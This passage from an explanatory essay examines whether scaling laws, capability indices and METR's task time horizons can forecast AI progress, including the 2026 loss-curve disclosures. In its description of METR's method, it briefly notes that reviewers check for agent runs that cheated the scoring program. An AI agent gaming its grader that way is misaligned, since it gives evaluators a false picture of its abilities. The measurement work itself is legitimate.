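Doubling the number of parameters halves the avoidable loss if d is 4, but halving it takes 1,024 times as many parameters if d is 40. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. As the training set grows, the distance from any new case to the nearest training example shrinks at a rate that also depends on d.

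Researchers can estimate d from distances between points in a trained network's internal activity, and use it to predict the exponent without fitting a loss curve. In experiments where one network learned to imitate another, Sharma and Kaplan could set d themselves, and the measured exponents closely matched 4/d. For GPT-type language models, they measured a dimension of at least 90, which gives an exponent of at most 0.044, but the measured exponent was 0.076. The theory allows this because data with a simpler structure can have an exponent higher than 4/d, but in that case the theory gives only a minimum rate of improvement. Bahri and colleagues also found a less clear match on standard image datasets.

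Under this theory, the law could end because the loss reaches the limit set by the data's own unpredictability, or because the model runs out of new data and starts memorizing. Sharma and Kaplan also suggest that a very large model might begin to detect extra dimensions in the data that are too thin for smaller models to detect, which would change the exponent. They predict that the law holds over a larger range of model sizes when d is higher, but they don't say where it ends for language models.

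### Skills learned in order of frequency

In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the most common. Suppose the i-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+s). A model that has learned the first n skills still fails whenever it needs one of the others, and their combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n^s. If every skill takes up about the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^(−s). A loss exponent of 0.1, for example, would mean that the skill frequencies fall as 1/i^1.1.

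*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have proved this relationship for several simplified learning problems. To prove it for ordinary text, someone would first have to list the skills and count how often each is useful. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) says that the link between such idealized models and the training of real language models is not well established. The theory also has no natural end point, because the loss keeps falling as long as there are rarer skills to learn. But if the frequencies of rare skills stopped following a power law, the loss would stop following one too.

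### Features that share space

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts instead from the space inside a model. A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. An m-dimensional space has only m directions at right angles to one another. Models have widths of a few thousand at most, but they have to represent more than 50,000 tokens and many abstract concepts.

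They do this through superposition, which means assigning features to directions that are almost at right angles, so that each feature overlaps slightly with the others. When the model reads one feature, it also picks up a little of the rest, and this interference adds to the loss in proportion to the square of the overlap. For geometric reasons, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m if the directions are well spread out, so the avoidable loss should also be proportional to 1/m, almost regardless of how common each feature is.

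Liu and colleagues checked this in a small network whose degree of superposition they could adjust. With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and the exponent depended on feature frequencies as in Michaud and colleagues' theory. With strong superposition, the exponent stayed close to 1 for a wide range of frequencies. In four families of language models, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which is close to but slightly below the value of 1 predicted from geometry.

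This explanation covers width but not the amount of data or the number of layers. Liu and colleagues also did not solve their small network mathematically. They expect further increases in width to become inefficient, and note that models with more than 70 billion parameters have grown mainly by adding layers. They do not identify a size at which the law would fail.

### Derivations from 2026

Cagnetta and colleagues derived the exponent for data from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them, n, increases. The second is how much easier the next token is to predict when a reader has seen n earlier tokens instead of only a few. Both follow approximate power laws:

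1. The correlation falls as n^(−β).
2. In a training set of D tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about D^(−1/2).
3. The model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)).
4. The avoidable uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−γ), so at that distance it is proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, they measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. They then trained small language models on different amounts of each text, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates without their having to adjust any constant. This is the closest scaling laws have come to the engineer's formula for the spring, although the researchers needed trained language models to estimate γ.

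The derivation also implies that the prediction should fail once the useful context becomes as long as the most text the model can take in at once. The experiments covered useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the theory applies to leading models, which train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time.

Liu and Gore propose that the exponents hardly depend on the text. Softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, shrinks the corrections the model receives in training as it becomes more certain, so the loss falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. They combine this with the superposition result and a similar rule for the number of layers. For a model of the best shape, both a and b should then equal 1/3, and the avoidable loss should fall as C^(−1/6),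 so halving it would take 64 times the compute. The values of b from the 2022 fit and the replication, 0.28 and 0.37, are on either side of their prediction.

The two theories have different consequences for large models. With 100 times as much data, the part of the loss due to limited data falls to 22% of its former value if the exponent is 1/3, but only to 52% if it is 0.141. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right, with the properties of the text controlling early training and softmax controlling the later stages, a hypothesis they say needs more testing.

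Some evidence already appears to conflict with Liu and Gore's hypothesis. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that changing a model's architecture improved the exponent. It estimates that the new design needs 1.6 times less compute than the standard one at the end of the measured range, and 2.7 times less at the scale of a large modern training run. If only the other constants had changed, the saving would have been the same at both scales. Liu and Gore allow for groups of architectures with different exponents, which makes their hypothesis compatible with this result but also harder to refute.

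### Do small exponents limit reliability?

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) compares scaling laws with the theory of errors in scientific simulation. A scientist who simulates heat flow on a grid of G points can work out the size of the error in advance. It falls as G^(−p/d), where d is the number of dimensions and p depends on the method. When there are many dimensions, scientists use random sampling instead, and the error falls as G^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many samples.

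For language models, Coveney and Succi take exponents from the 2020 law, including 0.05 for compute. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Even with an exponent of 0.1, which they call generous, it takes about a thousand times the resources. They conclude that making language models larger cannot by itself make them reliable enough for scientific work. They acknowledge that a grid method would do far worse on text. To reach an exponent of 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions, it would need an order of accuracy of p = 100, when p is typically 2.

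The figure of a million depends on the 2020 law's formula, which has no E and so treats all loss as error, including the part that comes from the unpredictability of text. With the replication's constants, the avoidable loss falls as C^(−0.18), so halving it takes about 50 times the compute, which is still expensive but which developers can often afford.

Coveney and Succi's argument also depends on loss measuring how reliable a model's answers are. But they call loss a "pseudo-metric", because predicting a slightly different word often does no harm and the lowest possible loss may not give the best model. If so, a slow fall in loss does not prove that mistakes in answers fall slowly. They also leave out models trained to reason through problems, for which they consider loss an even poorer guide.

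Their point about error theory is more convincing. Someone running a simulation knows why the error falls at a certain rate and what the method requires, such as a grid fine enough to capture the smallest features. Language model researchers have several theories that predict different exponents, and the developer of a very large model does not know which will apply.

### The five tests

Scaling laws do best on the question about interventions, since developers can set N and D. But each set of constants applies to a particular architecture, type of data and training method. Besiroglu and colleagues note that one group found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality text. Someone with only the formula could not predict the effect of such a change, much as Haavelmo's driver could not predict the effect of new spark plugs.

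The laws have also accurately predicted results outside the fitted data, in some cases at more than 100 times the compute. When predictions failed, the cause was often the form of the equation or the fitting method, which researchers could correct. This record justifies considerable confidence in a forecast for the next, somewhat larger model in a series. It justifies much less confidence in a forecast for a model 10,000 times beyond the data, because equations that fit the data equally well can give very different predictions at that scale.

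Scaling laws rest only partly on independently tested principles. Researchers can measure the overlap between features or the correlation between words separately from the scaling law, as engineers measure the properties of steel. But no theory yet supplies all five constants in the formula, and the main theories differ on whether the exponents depend on the training text.

Users also can't say very precisely where a law will stop holding. The formula has a floor, E, but two fits to data from the same experiments gave values of 1.69 and 1.82. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory includes a clearer limit, which nobody has tested on a leading model.

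The largest gap is that the formula gives only a model's error in predicting text, known as its loss. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, point out that the law for loss is easy to falsify, since loss would only have to stop falling as compute increased. They add that the law would be of little interest if lower loss did not also bring new abilities, but it does not predict which abilities will appear or when.

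## Does lower prediction error tell us what a model can do?

To get from loss to abilities, researchers fit a second curve, which converts loss into a score on a benchmark. It is usually S-shaped, because scores start at the level of guessing and cannot go above 100%:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−k(L₀ − L)))

Here L is the loss, g is the score from pure guessing, and L₀ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between guessing and perfect. The constant k sets how steeply scores rise as loss falls. Each benchmark has its own k and L₀, and researchers estimate both from the scores of past models, not from theory.

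Any error in the loss forecast carries over into the second curve. The two sets of Chinchilla constants give loss forecasts that differ by 0.098 for a model with 7 trillion parameters. If a benchmark has a k of 20, random guessing scores zero, and L₀ lies midway between the two forecasts, the higher loss implies a score of 27% and the lower loss implies 73%.

In practice, the method predicts scores accurately on only some benchmarks. Researchers used small models to predict how models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters would score on eight benchmarks. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four benchmarks and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four.

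A model with lower loss can score worse on a test, partly because loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. To get a multiple-choice question right, the model must also give that answer a higher probability than any wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40% and three wrong options 20% each, so it gets the question right. If a larger model gives the right option 45% and one of the wrong options 50%, its loss is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

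### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that on some tasks, such as arithmetic, small models did no better than chance, while models above a certain size did far better. They called such abilities emergent. If abilities could appear this abruptly as models grew, a smooth loss curve would be a poor guide to them.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University replied in 2023 that the scoring method was often responsible. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it earns the point with probability p¹⁰:

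| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model can improve steadily at predicting single tokens while its score on a task that gives no partial credit stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of these jumps became smooth.

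This made sudden abilities less mysterious but not much easier to forecast. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with only nine of its ten digits right. To predict when a model will succeed, a forecaster has to know how many steps the task takes, how reliably the model completes each one, and whether it can notice and fix its own mistakes.

In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reexamined existing data on 46 tasks and found that benchmark scores followed a simple, predictable trend as loss fell in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, stayed flat or got worse. Small changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on a different text, could make a predictable task unpredictable. The models were small by today's standards, so the 39% may not apply to leading ones, but the result shows that we can't assume benchmark scores will follow a predictable trend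 as loss falls.

Some researchers now fit benchmark scores directly to training compute instead of predicting loss first, which avoids adding the errors of two fits. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of forecasting how well AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would score on benchmarks. Some methods predicted scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as the main statistical factor behind a model's results on many tests, and then converted that into a score. Capability indexes are appealing largely because a combined measure is usually steadier than any single test.

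### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmarks of very different difficulty. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay he wrote as a contractor for the research organization Forethought, explains its main equation:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model 1 unit below it scores 27%.

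We can use the equation to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, the third model is 2 units above the old model and 1 unit below the new one, so the new model is 3 units above the old one.

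Epoch AI does this for about 200 models and 50 benchmarks at once, finding the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, so many comparisons depend on such chains. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score went from 2.7 on an early version of the index to 150 on the current one only because Epoch AI changed the scale.

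### Does the index have equal units?

Unequal units distort a trend, though an arbitrary zero does not. Anyone who says that progress is exponential or has slowed assumes that each step on the scale represents the same amount of capability. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units.

The size of a step in the index depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. Under that curve, raising a score from 88% to 98% counts for almost twice as much as raising it from 27% to 50%. Under a straight line, the first gain would count for less than half as much as the second. Epoch AI also tried a straight line with cutoffs at 0% and 100%. The two versions explained 86.8% and 86.4% of the variation in scores, too small a difference to say which is right.

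Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the choice of curve changes the overall picture little. He worries more that benchmarks change along with the models. Researchers design new tests to separate the latest models from one another, and from 2024 many of those tests concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These tests suited the reasoning models that companies were then introducing, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. The statistical method can correct for this only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which he doubts.

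The index appears to speed up at about the same time. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, after which the top score rose about 90% faster than before. Lewis thinks at least part of this acceleration could come from the tests.

Lewis makes a similar argument about time horizons, which appear to grow exponentially. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates them from a fixed set of tasks. He found that each additional 6 percentage points of tasks completed corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so linear growth in the share of tasks completed appears as exponential growth in the horizon. He suggests that this happens because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, the exponential curve would reflect the use of human time as the unit at least as much as it reflects the AI.

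Treating capability as proportional to time horizon also leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The 426-minute gain from this one update would then be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5.

### Replies to the argument about units

Many forecasts don't need equal units. A prediction that a model will reach an index score of 170 by a certain date is right or wrong however much capability a point represents. Lewis accepts that the measures usually put models in the right order. A forecaster who knows what models at a given score can do could also use a trend in the index without claiming that capability itself grows linearly or exponentially. But if the tests change, a score of 170 may no longer represent the same abilities.

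A sudden change of slope is also harder to dismiss as an artifact of the index than a gradual curve. If a smooth formula converts index points into true capability, a slope that suddenly doubles on one scale also doubles on the other. A smooth conversion can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't create a sudden change of slope. With a few noisy data points, though, it is difficult to tell a sudden change from a gradual one, and Lewis's point about changing tests means that the conversion itself could change suddenly.

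Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. Lewis notes that WeirdML is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, so the lack of acceleration there fits his explanation. Epoch AI suggests another explanation that also fits, which is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions.

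The timing at different companies is more informative. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separates the index by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If the newer tests had inflated everyone's progress, both companies should have sped up at the same time. Tests that favored reasoning models could still have raised OpenAI's measured progress first, since it introduced such models earlier. Nostalgebraist suspects that each company had the same one-time speedup when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding what works.

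Lewis admits that his evidence would look the same if the acceleration were real. He compares the present situation to that of early thermometers, when mercury and alcohol gave slightly different scales and scientists had no theory to choose between them. Scientists eventually found one, and AI researchers might too, but for now a change in an index's slope is weak evidence unless something measured separately changes with it.

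### OpenAI's loss figures

Loss looks like a good candidate for that separate measurement, because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. AI companies rarely release such figures. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge body of data. He therefore sees loss as central to understanding progress, and hopes companies will use it in shared safety standards.

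Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It covered 13 models that OpenAI had tested on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses over time, meeting in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

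Because loss is a natural logarithm, a fall of 0.022 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 means it rises by about 17%.

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was a temporary exception, and steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

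With only 13 models, the size of the change depends on how one draws the lines. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR now estimates the change at between four and ten times, and that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break at the same point. If capability depended smoothly on loss alone, a change that large should have appeared in both indices.

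### Better scores at the same loss

Capability clearly depends on something besides prediction error. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, but explains that it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

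Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used to show how much this leaves out. They combine OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

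OpenAI's o1 and o3 were its early reasoning models. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of these models, by more than a year's progress at the pre-2026 rate, but it scored 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

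Kaplan concludes that loss usually sets a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum. A forecaster who had only the loss curve would have seen almost no progress at OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025, even though its models improved enormously in that time. The capability scores have uncertain units, as Lewis argues, but this comparison depends only on their order, in which o3 ranks above both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

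### Why did loss fall faster in 2026?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI actually got faster at improving its pretrained models and will continue at the new pace. Mowshowitz thinks the data should make people more confident that progress is accelerating. One possible cause is that AI systems now do part of the research, although a bend in a loss curve is not enough to establish this.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks the acceleration comes mostly from a backlog. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and could also use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research arriving at once. Gw doesn't claim to be certain, but treats this as the default explanation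 unless someone offers a better one.

The numbers are compatible with a backlog. Cotra and Denain's two lines fall by a total of about 0.19 from late 2022 to late 2026, or slightly less than 0.05 a year. Steady progress at that rate, with the results held back until 2026, would have produced the same total fall. The underlying rate would then be about twice the slope before the break and a third of the slope after it.

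The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected its figures for this. If a new tokenizer makes tokens 5% longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and a loss of 0.90 per token becomes 0.945 even though the model predicts the text equally well. That increase would cancel two years of progress at the earlier rate. A tokenizer change in 2024 could therefore have made the years before the break look flatter than they were, but it could not have caused the steep fall in 2026.

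The training data may matter more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They judged the models by benchmark scores because models trained on different data can't be compared fairly by their loss on a fixed text. OpenAI's test text is entirely code. If its 2026 models trained on more code, or on code more like the test text, their loss would fall faster on this text than on others.

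On December 5, METR's researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a further hypothesis for why the capability indices did not break when loss did. METR describes their note as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll summarizes it, models differ in how well they use a long output, for example to work through a problem before answering. Benchmark scores can rise because a model gets better at this, even if its loss stays the same. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so they measure a mixture of this ability and the one that loss measures, and the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

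Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 support the first half of this hypothesis. The second half requires a coincidence, because gains from long outputs would have to slow at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. Moving staff and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining might produce that pattern, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company did this.

### Data that could decide between them

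The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What further data should show |
|---|---|
| Lasting acceleration | Loss keeps falling by about 0.16 a year after 2026 |
| Backlog | The fall slows to about 0.05 a year, and most of the improvements in the 2026 models date from 2024 and 2025 |
| Measurement artifact | The break shrinks or disappears on other kinds of text, or when loss is calculated per character instead of per token |
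| Better use of long outputs | Benchmark scores do have a break in 2026 if models must answer immediately, without working through the problem |

OpenAI could supply most of this now by retesting the same 13 models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would also like to see their loss plotted against training compute instead of release date. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as their predecessors, OpenAI only used more compute, but if they lie below it, OpenAI also found better methods or data.

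Anthropic's curve is the only independent evidence so far. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies use different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The difference in shape supports gw's explanation for much of OpenAI's break, since a company without a backlog should have a smaller break. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain a speedup at Anthropic, so some of the acceleration may be real at both companies.

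## Do task time horizons forecast what AI systems will be able to do?

Time horizons are easier to translate into what a model can do than a loss of 0.85 or an index score of 170, because they are measured in hours of human work. They also put very different systems on one scale. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains that this is useful because nobody has built tests hard enough to challenge the AI systems of 2035, so nobody can forecast those systems' benchmark scores. Hours of work have no upper limit, so METR can add longer tasks and keep the same graph.

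That graph is now central to many AI forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared it to the Keeling Curve, the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that carbon dioxide is a directly measured physical quantity, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate.

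### From timed tasks to a trend

METR's researchers introduced the method in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, set it out, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where it has no reliable times, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.
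2. It runs each AI agent on the same tasks, now six times per task, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program.
3. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that gives the probability of success for tasks of any length.
4. It finds the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, which is the model's time horizon.
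5. It plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the most capable models and fits a straight line. On this scale a straight line means exponential growth, and the slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h is the 50% horizon. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates, such as h(1/4)^(1/β) for 80%. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

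The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time people need for a task, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

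### The doubling time has shortened

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and calculated the doubling time again:

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

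Growth was faster after 2023 with either set of tasks, so the speedup does not depend on the revision. But much of the difference between the two columns comes from the choice of tasks. The new tasks made the line steeper by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

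In November 2026, METR published results from a larger set of tasks, which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time as about 3.6 months (about 110 days) and says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That doubling time is between January's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the trend seems to have continued at roughly its recent pace.

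Models did less well on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer at once, as in mathematics and coding, and less easily where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A time horizon of a work week is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can do work that depends on this kind of judgment.

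### How far away is a year of work?

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about one work year. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the number of doublings is

log₂(2,000/12) = 7.4

If each doubling takes 7 months, the required doublings take 52 months, and the forecast date is mid-2030. If each takes 3.6 months, they take 27 months, and the date is spring 2028. An error in the starting point has a smaller effect. If Opus 4.6's real horizon was 6 hours, the forecaster needs only one more doubling, which adds 7 months to the first forecast and 3.6 to the second.

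Both forecasts assume that growth stays exponential. Growth could instead follow an S-curve over time, exponential at first and then leveling off at a ceiling, K. If E is the horizon that purely exponential growth would give, a standard S-curve gives

horizon = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is much smaller than K, the denominator is close to 1, and the two curves are almost the same. The next table shows how long this lasts:

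| Doublings at the early rate | No ceiling | Ceiling of 2,000 hours | Ceiling of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 11.9 hours | 11.3 hours |
| 2 | 48 hours | 46.9 hours | 38.7 hours |
| 4 | 192 hours | 175 hours | 98 hours |
| 7.4 | 2,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 182 hours |

In the first row, the curves differ by at most 6%, while METR's error bars often extend a factor of two in both directions. In the last row, the curves differ by a factor of 11.

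METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that fitting an S-curve to only its early part can give very different ceilings depending on small differences in the data. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the graph, but growth could still approach one soon.

To find out, a forecaster has to examine what causes the growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post written after the January revision, suggests that horizons grew faster from 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of their computing power, they can no longer expand it faster than everything else. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, though METR's November figures do not yet show a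 slowdown.

### The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons

The measurements are weakest for long tasks, which matter most for the forecast. In the January 2026 set, 31 tasks had a length of 8 hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the length of the rest. The set had no tasks longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

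By then, the best models could do most of the tasks. A METR researcher notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, though it was reliable on only four. With so few tasks beyond a model's abilities, the 50% point depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much Opus 4.6's horizon moves:

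| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Make both of the last two changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because the model's horizon falls even though it gets credit for more successes. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. A logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently throughout, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for longer and then drop steeply, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

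The correction for errors in human times is very uncertain, but the errors are clearly large. METR finds that about 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their recorded lengths, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be among the longest.

Most of these changes stay within METR's error bars only because the bars are so wide. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for overlapping substantially even though the second model is obviously more capable. The graph can show a trend over several years but often can't rank models released within a few months of each other.

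The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts, uncertain times and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

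This happens because multiplying every human time by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler identifies one that can't be tested with the available data. METR may have assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short relative to those for short tasks. If the times for the longest tasks should be doubled, for example, ten measured doublings would really be eleven, and horizons would have been growing faster than the graph shows.

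Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline was close to METR's line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where all tasks were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The spline also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

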